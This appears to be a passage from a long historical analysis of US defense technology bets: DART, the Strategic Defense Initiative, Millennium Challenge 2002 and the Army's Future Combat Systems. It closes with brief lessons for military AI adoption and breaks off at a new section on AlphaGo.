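DARPA's best-known AI success of the period was a logistics planning tool. As American forces began moving to Saudi Arabia in August 1990, Ted Kral of the contractor BBN proposed software to help schedule the transport of troops and equipment from Europe. The resulting Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) let planners change a schedule and quickly see whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out.

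Hedberg (2002) reports that Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, claimed that within a few months DART had repaid the agency's entire 30-year investment in AI. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a 1994 Commerce Department report claiming that DART repaid the entire US government's investment in AI research over 30 years. Reis had an obvious interest in the result, and the Commerce Department's claim is independent evidence only if its analysts did their own accounting. Tate gives no figure for the savings.

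An auditor checking the claim that DART repaid DARPA's AI spending in four months would need to know what DARPA had spent. Roland and Shiman report that one AI portfolio at the agency grew from $14 million a year to $44 million with Strategic Computing. Applying the lower rate to 24 years and the higher one to six gives $600 million, a very rough total that ignores inflation and other AI work. DART would therefore have had to save $150 million a month. Savings that large should show up in the military's bills for chartered ships and aircraft. The first units also left before DART existed, so an auditor could compare their movements with later ones, allowing for differences in distance and cargo.

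Even if DART's savings were real, AI would account for only part of them, because DART also relied on ordinary databases and displays. But the military used DART in a war, on a narrow problem where people checked the results, so it is a counterexample to the view that defense AI produced only demonstrations.

### Do the old failures apply to learned models?

Translation and expert systems failed mainly because they relied on hand-written knowledge, which is much less of a problem for models that learn from data. Schwartz complained that AI lacked a general principle of self-organization. Training a network on examples is a good candidate, since much the same procedure now produces programs that translate, recognize images and write software. His objection was sound in 1987 but is no longer a good reason to dismiss AI.

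Learned models can still fail when conditions differ from their training data, and militaries have few examples of major wars to train them on. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) found that the Pentagon could not yet ensure the safety and performance of AI through testing. They expected most AI in weapon systems to need more than ten years of sustained investment from 2019 before wide use. Their point about testing still holds, although their remark that deep-learning programs are highly specific to one application is now outdated.

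Computing power is no longer as scarce. A phone can now exceed the 1983 plan's target processing rate for machine vision, though the largest models need data centers that no vehicle can carry. Progress is also far easier to measure, because developers and outside groups regularly publish scores on shared tests. Those scores may still be a poor guide to performance in the field, just as a smooth run on a test road was to performance in open country.

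The failures are therefore a weaker reference class than their number suggests. Several had the same cause, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to independent trials. Most of the promised abilities also arrived eventually. Free online services were translating Russian well enough to follow by the late 2000s, about 50 years later than the Georgetown researchers had hoped, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers about 40 years after DARPA planned its robot vehicle. An official who expected such delays would have budgeted well for most of the century but could have missed the change in methods that ended them.

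## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in a televised speech on March 23, 1983, the same year DARPA planned Strategic Computing. The Nuclear Museum quotes him asking American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The program never deployed a defense against Soviet missiles, though it cost more than $30 billion over the next decade, according to GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress.

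Most of the optimism about SDI came from the White House and a few outside advisers, although the program is the standard example of a defense establishment being too credulous. Many of the officials responsible for it had doubts, and the secretary of defense had opposed the idea six weeks before Reagan announced it.

### The route to the speech

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, belonged to a small group of Reagan's friends and supporters who urged him at a meeting in January 1982 to start a missile-defense program. *The High Frontier* (Baucom, 1989), a history by the SDI office's historian, follows their campaign and a rival one by Daniel Graham, the retired general who had rejected the particle-beam alarm of 1977. Graham wanted more than 400 satellites, each carrying at least 40 interceptors, and claimed the country could deploy them in five or six years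 for $12.6 billion. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, ordered a study that cast doubt on the plan.

George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, asked a panel that included Teller to look into new weapons. The panel concluded that technology was unlikely to give the president any major new strategic options. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* calls the panel's recommendations lukewarm.

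The idea might have stalled there if the government had not been struggling to find a way to base a new missile, the MX, so that it could survive a Soviet first strike. Officials had considered more than thirty options since the 1970s. Congress had rejected the latest in December 1982, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff split over it. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, decided that the search was hopeless. On January 20, 1983, he had lunch with Teller and asked whether the national laboratories could develop the main parts of a missile defense within twenty years. Teller said yes. He was excited about a weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. Watkins thought it was politically impossible to put such a weapon in space, but he left convinced that some kind of defense was the solution.

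His staff wrote a five-minute briefing. A panel of civilian advisers told him to be cautious and compared the technical problem to the Apollo program. On Saturday, February 5, he presented the idea to the other chiefs. He later told WGBH that, as far as he knew, none of them had already taken a position. The chiefs, who had been discussing the MX for months, adopted his position in that one meeting.

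Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, opposed the proposal but thought the president should hear it. On February 11 Reagan asked each chief whether he agreed, and each said it was time to explore missile defense. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* describes the supporting paper as the views of Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, issued under Watkins' name. Baucom found that the participants' memories conflict, and one of Watkins' aides thought it more likely that Watkins had influenced McFarlane.

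McFarlane had reasons to want the program whether or not it worked. He hoped it would outflank the nuclear freeze movement and give the Soviets something to bargain over. His colleague John Poindexter doubted that a defense was technically feasible but thought it reasonable to investigate. The chiefs had endorsed only exploration.

Reagan's speech asked for much more, and few people had a chance to object. McFarlane drafted the passage on missile defense and kept it from Keyworth until days before the broadcast. Keyworth was "dumbfounded" but agreed to support it. Thomas Niles, a diplomat, told the oral-history association ADST that there had been no consultation within the government. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Reagan had received no advice about the speech from the Joint Chiefs. But they had recommended the general idea, and Reagan cited them by name in *Announcement of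 Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), which made their request for research look like military backing for his larger goal.

The president had already committed himself when the technical study began. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led a panel that spent the summer of 1983 studying how to eliminate the missile threat. Its task was to choose a research program rather than advise him whether to have one. The panel recommended a large program, and in 1984 the Pentagon opened the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) under General James Abrahamson.

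### The X-ray laser

Teller's favorite weapon, Excalibur, was a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin metal rods. In the instant before the explosion vaporized the rods, X-rays from the bomb would excite their atoms, and each rod would emit an intense beam in the direction it pointed. One bomb might therefore destroy many missiles. Submarines would launch it when an attack began.

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Teller had helped found, tested the idea underground in Nevada. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that the laser was entering its engineering phase, meaning the basic science was settled. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought this was untrue and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. A year later Teller told senior officials that a laser the size of an executive desk might be able to shoot down the entire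 Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another correction, which the director also blocked.

Scientists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, suspected that the tests had exaggerated the laser's brightness. The measuring instruments used beryllium mirrors, which glowed when the X-rays hit them, so the sensors recorded some light that had not come from the laser. Woodruff resigned his position in October 1985, but the dispute did not become public until 1987.

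The American Physical Society, the main professional association of American physicists, reviewed the research and accepted that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser. But it said nobody had shown that a militarily useful one was possible. Air absorbs X-rays, so the weapon could not hit anything below about 80 kilometers. A missile whose engines burned out below that height would have been safe during its launch. Officials who read Teller's letters had no way to learn that the manager in charge disagreed with him.

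### Lasers and particle beams

That review was part of a wider study of beam weapons published in 1987, *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues. Several members of the group worked at military or weapons laboratories. The group compared what each kind of weapon had achieved with what missile defense would require.

| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
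|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer (ultraviolet gas) laser | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser | About 1 megawatt at its peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Neutral particle beam | Enough energy or enough current, but not both | About 100 times |

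A laser on the ground would also have to shine through turbulent air, which spreads the beam. The mirror that had helped change Keyworth's mind about missile defense corrects for this by continually bending its surface. An early version had 69 adjustable supports, while a weapon would need at least 10,000. Clouds would block the beam, and the physicists calculated that the country would need five widely separated sites for at least one to be clear 99.7 percent of the time. That implies that clouds would cover each site about 31 percent of the time.

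Bloembergen and colleagues said that even in the best of circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether beam weapons could work. Gregory Canavan, a Los Alamos physicist, answered with a 70-page paper and disputed ten technical points with the study's cochairmen in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*.

The program's later spending tested the more cautious estimate. GAO's 1993 audit *Ballistic Missile Defense* reports that SDIO had spent $4.9 billion on beam weapons over nine years, about $800 million less than its 1984 plan had called for over six. SDIO still had no weapon ready to deploy, despite having received about 86 percent of the planned sum, before adjusting for inflation. Supporters could fairly say that Congress had underfunded the work and stretched it out.

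### Could anyone trust the software?

Even with perfect weapons, computers would have had to track thousands of objects and assign targets within minutes. In 1985, David Parnas, a computer scientist with a long record of defense work, joined a nine-member SDIO panel on the problem. He resigned on June 28 and later published the eight essays he had sent with his resignation as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

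Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge that holds 10 tons and 20 tons will almost certainly hold 15, but a program that handles 10 targets and 20 targets may crash at 15, because one wrong instruction can change everything that follows. Programmers normally find such errors when people use the program, and then fix them. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that Parnas thought realistic testing of a missile defense would never be possible. Its first real use would be in a nuclear war, when the enemy would choose the conditions and the programmers would have no time for repairs.

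To be 95 percent confident that a system fails in fewer than one attack in 100, engineers would need about 300 realistic trials without a failure, but those working on SDI could not expect to run any realistic trials.

The rest of the panel answered in December 1985 with the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could exist within several years. The report thanked Parnas and conceded much to him, agreeing that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war and that software was approaching firm limits of complexity and reliability. It also found the contractors' designs deficient. They had designed the weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, despite the Fletcher panel's warning against this.

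The group's solution was to make the parts of the system depend less on one another. It compared the defense to America's own missiles, which nobody had tested all at once either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect roughly 800 hits from 1,000, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. For the defense, it proposed small groups of satellites that could fight without constant instructions from a central computer. It estimated that close coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent, so the defense would lose little by giving most of it up.

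Having the satellites operate independently was a good safeguard against one error bringing down the whole network, but a weaker one against errors that every satellite shared. If they all ran the same program and a new Soviet decoy fooled it, they would all fail together.

The two sides also judged the software against different goals. Parnas held it to Reagan's promise that the country could stop relying on nuclear retaliation. The Eastport group did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect and thought they would mainly make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. A defense that fails unpredictably might create that uncertainty, but no president could rely on it to replace retaliation.

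### Nitze's test

DeLauer told Congress in 1983 that no defense would work if the Soviets could add missiles without limit. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, turned that objection into a test in February 1985. A defense had to survive attack and be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding enough defense to stop another missile had to cost less than the missile. Otherwise the Soviets would build more missiles. Reagan adopted the test as policy, and later that year Congress barred deployment unless the president certified that the system met it.

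The Eastport group's figures show how demanding the test was. An interceptor in orbit with a range of 2,000 kilometers can reach about 2.5 percent of the earth's surface. The satellites keep moving, so only one in 40 is in range of a given missile field at any moment. If the Soviets add one missile to that field, the United States must put 40 more interceptors in orbit, even if they never miss. If the missile costs $50 million, the United States breaks even only when each interceptor costs $1.25 million or less, including its launch and its share of the satellite that carries it.

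| Soviet choice | Interceptors to add | Break-even price of each |
|---|---|---|
| One more missile at a single field | 40 | $1.25 million |
| One more missile, in fields spread over 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers | 10 | $5 million |
| One more missile at a single field, with faster engines that halve the interceptors' reach | 160 | About $310,000 |

Halving the reach quarters the area that each interceptor covers, which is why the last number is so high. (The example ignores interceptors that miss the launch and attack warheads later in flight, when they would also face decoys.)

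Graham's $12.6 billion plan works out to less than $800,000 per interceptor. At that price, his system passes in the first two cases and fails in the third. The argument was therefore about whether anyone could build interceptors that cheaply, and whether the Soviets could build faster missiles without spending much more. At 1980s prices, the launch alone would have cost around $1 million for a 100-kilogram interceptor.

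Nitze's test was useful because it set out in advance what evidence would justify deployment and gave supporters a way to win the argument. Brilliant Pebbles, SDIO's later plan for thousands of small, self-guided interceptors, was partly an attempt to meet that test.

### The 1984 interception

On June 10, 1984, an Army interceptor launched from the Pacific destroyed a dummy warhead in space by colliding with it, without using explosives. This was the fourth flight of the Homing Overlay Experiment, which the Army had begun before SDI. The first three flights had missed their targets.

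In 1993 scientists who had worked on the project told a newspaper that someone had rigged the fourth test, in 1984, to secure money from Congress. The Los Angeles Times reported the allegation in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that there had been a plan to deceive the Soviets by making near misses look like hits. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth test the interceptor did hit its target, which it had found with its own infrared sensor.

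However, the Army had made the target easier for that sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable given the engineers' uncertainty about the sensor, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about either the enhancement or the deception plan. The test was good evidence that one fast object could hit another in space but, like Mitchell's bombing of an anchored battleship, did little to show whether the weapon could hit an enemy trying to evade it.

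Readers needed to treat SDIO's own reports with similar care. In its 1992 audit *Strategic Defense Initiative*, GAO examined seven flight tests and found that SDIO had inaccurately described some results of four of them.

### What the program achieved

President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's goal in 1991 to stopping limited attacks. In May 1993, with the Soviet Union gone, President Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, announced the "end of the Star Wars era." He renamed the organization, prioritized defenses against shorter-range missiles, and reduced Brilliant Pebbles to a research effort.

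Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, another former SDIO director, defended the $30 billion that September in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). SDI's defenders usually argue that it helped end the Cold War. Soviet leaders did take it seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory.

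The evidence that SDI forced Soviet concessions is much weaker. Pavel Podvig, an arms control researcher who studied the papers of a Soviet official, found that the Soviets planned countermeasures and some missile-defense work of their own but did not spend ruinously in response. Soviet scientists had also told Gorbachev that countermeasures would be cheaper than the defense. In 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which suggests he had become less worried about it. The program may have drawn him into negotiations, but it also prevented an agreement at Reykjavik.

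SDI's technical legacy is easier to see. The Patriot PAC-3 and THAAD interceptors, which destroy shorter-range missiles by hitting them, grew out of work that SDI funded. The United States also has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small number of long-range missiles. They have hit their targets in a little over half of tests, and decoys are still a problem for the system. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reviewed a 1997 flight of a sensor for that system. The contractors said the flight had achieved its main objectives despite some abnormalities in the sensor.

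Plans for interceptors in orbit have also returned. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that would include them. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and promised to have it working before he left office in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the same month that orbiting interceptors able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome in July 2025.

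Reusable rockets have made launches several times cheaper than in the 1980s, so an official who rejects Golden Dome based on the old prices is repeating a judgment without checking it. But an orbiting interceptor still spends nearly all its time out of range of enemy launch sites, and Russia and China can add missiles, so Nitze's 1985 test still applies.

### What the skeptics could stop

The skeptics inside the government could not stop the announcement, because most of them did not know about it. Weinberger, who did know, passed the proposal on and later became one of SDI's strongest public supporters. After the speech, officials who doubted the program were arguing against a president's stated goal. Woodruff could not even correct a letter, and Parnas could reach the public only by resigning. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* identified Parnas as the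 first SDIO-hired scientist known to have quit.

They also could not stop the research. In 1987 a Defense Science Board panel under Robert Everett, one of the two dissenters on Strategic Computing, found that because of gaps in the design, no one could confidently estimate the first system's performance, cost or schedule. The Pentagon moved that system to the next stage of development anyway. Each warning that the technology was immature could also be used to argue for funding more research.

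The skeptics had more success against deployment, which the law allowed only after the president certified that a system met Nitze's test. No president ever did so for SDI. Congress also repeatedly gave SDI less money than the White House requested and limited its tests in space.

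## Network-centric warfare and the Future Combat Systems, 1998 to 2009

Enthusiasm for network-centric warfare came from inside the armed services, whereas officials who doubted missile defense had to argue against a president. Advocates expected networks of sensors and computers to change war as much as they were changing business, and events have mostly supported that view. But the Army's largest attempt to act on the idea, the Future Combat Systems (FCS), cost about $14 billion and never equipped the brigades the Army had promised.

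### The theory

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, set out the theory of network-centric warfare in January 1998 in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. They argued first that networks would let forces act faster. For example, if a scout sees tanks moving at 30 kilometers an hour and his report takes 20 minutes to pass through several headquarters to the artillery, the tanks will have moved 10 kilometers before anyone fires. If the sighting appears at once on the gunners' screens and they fire within a minute, the tanks will have moved only 500 meters. Units that see the same picture might also coordinate without waiting for orders, which proponents called self-synchronization. They insisted in *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* that the theory was about human behavior and not narrowly about technology.

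The second argument came from Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet. Metcalfe's law states that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its members. AFCEA, a military communications association, called this the fundamental principle behind network-centric thinking. *Network Centric Warfare*, a 1999 book by Alberts, Garstka and Stein that developed the theory, has an appendix on the law.

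A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A brigade with 150 networked vehicles therefore has 11,175 possible links, and one with 300 has 44,850, about four times as many.

The larger brigade does not necessarily fight four times as well. If each of 300 crews sends a report every ten minutes and every report goes to everyone, each crew receives one every two seconds, far too many to read during a battle. If software picks out the ten most useful reports for each crew, 300 crews receive 3,000 useful reports and 150 crews receive 1,500, so doubling the brigade only doubles the benefit. The extra links also do not supply more ammunition, and they spread mistaken reports as quickly as true ones.

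The Pentagon's 2001 case to Congress, which AFCEA summarizes, was more careful. It argued that a network improves information sharing, that sharing improves everyone's understanding of the situation, and that better understanding lets units coordinate themselves faster, which makes them dramatically more effective. The first step is nearly true by definition, but the last step, which matters most in battle, depends on what the enemy does.

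In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes objected that Cebrowski and Garstka had relied on studies of companies to predict dominance so total that enemies would have no choice but to submit. A retailer that connects its cash registers to its suppliers can trust its own sales figures, but an army has to learn about people who hide, lie and try to cut the connection.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

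Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had made "transformation" of the military his main goal, created an Office of Force Transformation in October 2001 and chose Cebrowski to run it. In his foreword to *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, which the office published in 2005, Cebrowski called the progress visible in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging."

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for all the services, tested related ideas in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that Congress ordered. The command reported that more than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the cost at $250 million.

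Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, Red, against an American force, Blue. He had argued for years against expecting technology to remove the uncertainty of war, so he was not a neutral observer. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes how he avoided Blue's eavesdropping by sending his most sensitive orders by courier and having airfields signal pilots with flashing lights. The control staff had assumed that if Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to cell and satellite phones that Blue could intercept.

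On July 26, Red rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. Blue had already issued demands with a deadline of July 27. Van Riper decided to strike first, using aircraft and missiles against Blue's fleet, which had 16 ships according to OODA Loop.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare examined the simulated hits and judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backward from the minimum Blue needed to continue. A flaw in the simulation did favor Red by preventing Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the officer removed every hit by such a missile, Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

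From July 29 the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to Red's units directly. Red's air-defense crews had to turn on their radars so Blue could find and destroy them. If that failed, the controllers planned to switch off the surviving defenses. When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, the controllers told Red to surrender two of them.

The controllers had a sensible reason to continue after the first battle, since live troops were waiting to carry out scheduled operations and stopping would have wasted most of the money. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* points out that Joint Forces Command acknowledged constraining Red so that Blue would win. The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but differ over whether the exercise was a fair test. It was not a fair test after July 29, because an enemy following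 a script cannot show whether a plan works against an enemy trying to win.

The most useful evidence came before the exercise became scripted. Blue's analysts had noticed that Red's aircraft seemed to be training for a nearly simultaneous attack on a valuable American unit. Blue had this information and was still surprised, so the Pentagon's chain of argument failed between sharing information and understanding it. In Fleet Problem IX in 1929, the umpires ruled that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga*, and the Navy learned from the loss. Joint Forces Command spent far more on an exercise that offered a similar lesson, then made that lesson harder to see.

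### An army built around the network

The Army had already committed itself to a much larger bet. In October 1999 its chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, said the Army should be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, a division in 120 hours and five divisions in 30 days. The Army had played little part in the Kosovo war that spring, partly because its heavy units took so long to move. Shinseki wanted vehicles that weighed 50 to 70 percent less than the M1 tank, which weighs about 70 tons.

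RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a study the Army commissioned after the program's cancellation, calls FCS the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had ever planned. The Army intended to develop almost all the equipment for a new kind of brigade at once and connect it through a wireless network.

| Group | Planned systems |
|---|---|
| Manned vehicles (8) | Tank replacement, infantry carrier, cannon, mortar, command, reconnaissance, recovery and medical vehicles |
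| Drones (4) | Four sizes of unmanned aircraft |
| Ground robots (3) | An armed vehicle, a load carrier that could also clear mines, and a small robot for soldiers on foot |
| Unattended equipment (3) | Ground sensors, a missile launcher and "intelligent" munitions |

### The 20-ton limit

The contractors could trade away all but two requirements. Each vehicle had to fit in a C-130, a transport plane that can carry about 20 tons, and had to weigh less than 20 tons when ready for combat.

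In war games of the late 1990s, the Army imagined huge vertical-takeoff aircraft that would land armored vehicles behind enemy lines. No such aircraft existed, and the Marine Corps' V-22 could lift only about 5 tons vertically, so planners used the C-130's capacity as a placeholder when setting the vehicles' weight limit. In October 2002 the Army dropped the future aircraft from its long-term budget but kept the weight limit.

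RAND also found no analysis behind the goal of deploying a brigade in 96 hours. A brigade would have had 200 to 300 armored vehicles. If each traveled alone in a C-130, a plane would have had to land every 19 to 29 minutes for four days, not counting flights for fuel and ammunition. In one Army experiment, ships delivered light vehicles from Washington State to Afghanistan faster than aircraft did.

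The Army's own transport engineers warned about the weight limit several times. In June 2002 they reported that a C-130 carrying 38,000 pounds (19 tons) might have no useful range from a hot or high airfield. In August they added that a combat vehicle could be expected to get about 25 percent heavier over its service life. Even in ideal conditions, half that gain would cut the plane's range to 30 nautical miles, and the full gain would leave it with none. The Army set the limit at 19 tons anyway. In April 2003, a month before full development began, the contractors' lowest estimate was 22.5 tons, even with the vehicle partly taken apart for the flight.

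Some officials saw the limit as a way to force engineers to invent, and an unrealistic limit can be useful for that in early research. But the Army then wrote the limit into its plans for how brigades would deploy and fight, so it could not relax the limit without revising those plans.

### Information instead of armor

A 20-ton vehicle cannot carry the armor of a 70-ton tank. The Army planned to make up for the difference with an approach it summarized as "see first, decide first, engage first." Sensors would find enemy forces at long range, the network would show every crew where they were, and precise weapons would destroy them before they could shoot. Crews would need less armor because the enemy would hit them less often.

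That plan depended on crews rarely being surprised. If the network warned a crew of nine ambushes out of ten, the crew would still have an 88 percent chance of being surprised at least once in 20 ambushes, and in a thinly armored vehicle it might not survive the first surprise. RAND stresses that the Army never assumed perfect intelligence, but the Army's 2002 plan called for no appreciable difference between the commander's digital map and what was happening on the ground.

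The same 2002 plan describes the kind of enemy that American troops later met in Iraq, fighters who mix with civilians, move in small groups and attack from close range. But the Army designed the brigade mainly for battles against other states' armored forces and assumed that the brigade would also dominate weaker opponents. In comments on the 2005 requirements, a reviewer at the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that sensors able to identify tanks might not identify insurgents in a village. The office that wrote the requirements replied that the review covered only the program's key performance measures and that it had never claimed to detect every threat.

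The political scientist Stephen Biddle objected more generally that what an army can see depends on terrain and on the enemy's skill at using it, so better sensors help much less against troops who disperse, dig in and camouflage themselves. He had strong evidence from Operation Anaconda, a battle in an Afghan valley in March 2002, a year before FCS entered full development. American forces had concentrated their surveillance on an area of about 10 by 10 kilometers, but Biddle found that they had identified fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before soldiers ran into them.

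In April 2003 an American armored battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad. Marcone later said he had received almost no useful warning before thousands of Iraqi troops counterattacked with tanks. His battalion won with heavy armor. Insurgents then attacked American vehicles with roadside bombs for years, and the Pentagon spent about $25 billion on heavily protected trucks known as MRAPs.

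### Growth and cancellation

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) reported that FCS needed 53 critical technologies, 34 million lines of software and connections to 157 other systems. The Army had allowed five and a half years for all of this, from the program's start to the production decision. GAO noted that developing a single major system had taken longer. The Army had begun full development in 2003, three years earlier than planned, when many of the technologies were still immature. According to Route Fifty's *GAO expresses doubts about FCS path* (2007), GAO held that all of the key technologies should have been mature by then.

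RAND's figures show what happened to the plan:

| | 2003 plan | 2005 plan | 2007 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems included | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Estimated total cost, in 2003 dollars | $77.8 billion | $120.2 billion | $113.2 billion |
| First battalion ready for use | December 2010 | December 2014 | August 2015 |
| Last of 15 brigades equipped | About 2017 | About 2023 | About 2028 |

In December 2007, after four and a half years of work, the first battalion was seven years and eight months away, one month further off than it had been in May 2003.

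The program office attributed 90 to 95 percent of the 2005 cost increase to changes the Army had made. By the office's breakdown, restoring four postponed systems accounted for only about a third of the increase, and much of the rest came from reorganizing the brigade and lengthening the schedule. The 2007 plan was back to 14 systems, though not exactly the original ones, and still cost 46 percent more than the first plan. Route Fifty reported a larger increase, from $91.4 billion to $163.7 billion, because those figures include inflation over a schedule that kept getting longer.

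By 2008 the software estimate had grown to 95.1 million lines of code, almost triple the original. According to Defense Industry Daily's *GAO Future Combat Systems Report* (2008), software controlled 95 percent of what FCS was supposed to do, and GAO could not tell when or even whether anyone could build the network. The program office replied that FCS was nowhere close to failure, as quoted in Nextgov's *GAO* (2008).

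GAO also proposed that the defense secretary set measurable criteria the program must meet to continue, as Government Executive's *GAO* (2008) reported. Nitze had done something similar for missile defense in 1985. FCS began without such criteria, so each missed target led to a new plan. GAO (2009) found that the Army had spent about 60 percent of the program's development money with the most expensive work still ahead.

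Robert Gates, the defense secretary, announced the end of the vehicle program on April 6, 2009, and the Pentagon formally canceled FCS that June. Gates said vehicles that relied on better information to make up for thinner armor did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. He also objected to the contractor's fees and to a plan that had no role for the new MRAPs. RAND puts spending by then at around $14 billion. Some of the smaller sensors, robots and drones continued in a follow-on program, but by 2012 only a few were still in development.

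Doubters had the transport engineers' calculations before full development began. But RAND found that the requirements were hard to relax because Shinseki had promised Congress and the public so much. The Army also treated its war games as proof that the concept worked, although they were originally meant to find problems with it. The carrier games at the Naval War College in the 1920s had been more useful because Reeves then tested their lessons on *Langley*, where the crew would see if an idea failed.

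### Where networks paid off

The Army benefited from a much simpler network during the same years. For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it put satellite transmitters and digital maps in more than 1,000 vehicles. Each vehicle reported its own position, so commanders could see where their units were without asking over the radio. This system, called blue-force tracking, located friendly forces, which is easier than locating enemies because friendly vehicles report their positions accurately and enemies try to hide theirs.

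Precision weapons also spread quickly. About 8 percent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A guided bomb needs accurate coordinates, so its value depends on the kind of connection between scouts and shooters that Cebrowski and Garstka had described.

Ukraine has gone further. Its Delta system combines drone video and reports from many sources on one map, and its artillery crews use tablets running software that volunteers began writing after Russia's first invasion in 2014. The developers of one such program, GIS Arta, claim it cut the time between finding a target and firing from 20 minutes to about one. Even if they exaggerate, faster firing is the benefit promised in the 1998 article.

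The war in Ukraine also supports Biddle's argument. Drones make it dangerous to gather vehicles in the open, so both armies spread out and dig in, and the front often moves slowly. Each side also jams the other's communications. Neither has given up armor, and crews weld metal cages onto their vehicles to protect them from drones.

### A sound trend and an unsound program

A forecast in the archive of the Naval Submarine League was right about a trend but badly wrong about its schedule. It predicted that home internet speeds would grow tenfold every two years, from 28.8 kilobits per second in 1996 to 2.88 gigabits in 2006. A typical American broadband connection in 2006 ran at a few megabits per second, about 100 times faster than in 1996 but roughly 1,000 times slower than the forecast. Planners would have been wrong to dismiss the trend, but equipment designed around the predicted speed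 would have needed a far faster connection than was typically available.

FCS was unusually dependent on its schedule because its parts depended on one another. The vehicles were safe only if the network worked, the network required radios that other programs were still developing, and the plan for moving the brigade required vehicles that stayed under 20 tons. Blue-force tracking, by contrast, was useful on the first few hundred vehicles, and if it had failed, their crews would still have had their armor.

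RAND's conclusion that the Army's intent was largely correct but its execution was poor seems too generous. Better management might have controlled the software and the contracts, but it could not have increased the weight a C-130 can carry or enabled a sensor to recognize an insurgent before he picked up a weapon. The Army's decision to give up armor before anyone had shown that information could replace it was unsound.

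The same distinction applies to current plans for an "AI-first" military, a phrase from the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy. Giving staff officers access to commercial AI models resembles blue-force tracking, because officers who find the models unhelpful can return to their old methods. A plan repeats the error of FCS if it gives up something valuable in advance, for example by dismissing experienced analysts or weapons testers because AI should soon do their work. Officials can expect AI to keep improving rapidly and still keep those people until the software has done the job under realistic conditions, including against an opponent free to interfere with it.

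## AI demonstrations and defense beliefs, from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

The Army designed the Future Combat Systems around a network it hoped to build. Since 2016, defense officials have more often had to assess AI systems that already worked, most of them built by companies for purposes other than defense. These systems helped persuade governments to open AI offices and spend more on AI. Few of the resulting decisions concerned AGI, even when the company that made the system was trying to build AGI.

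### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

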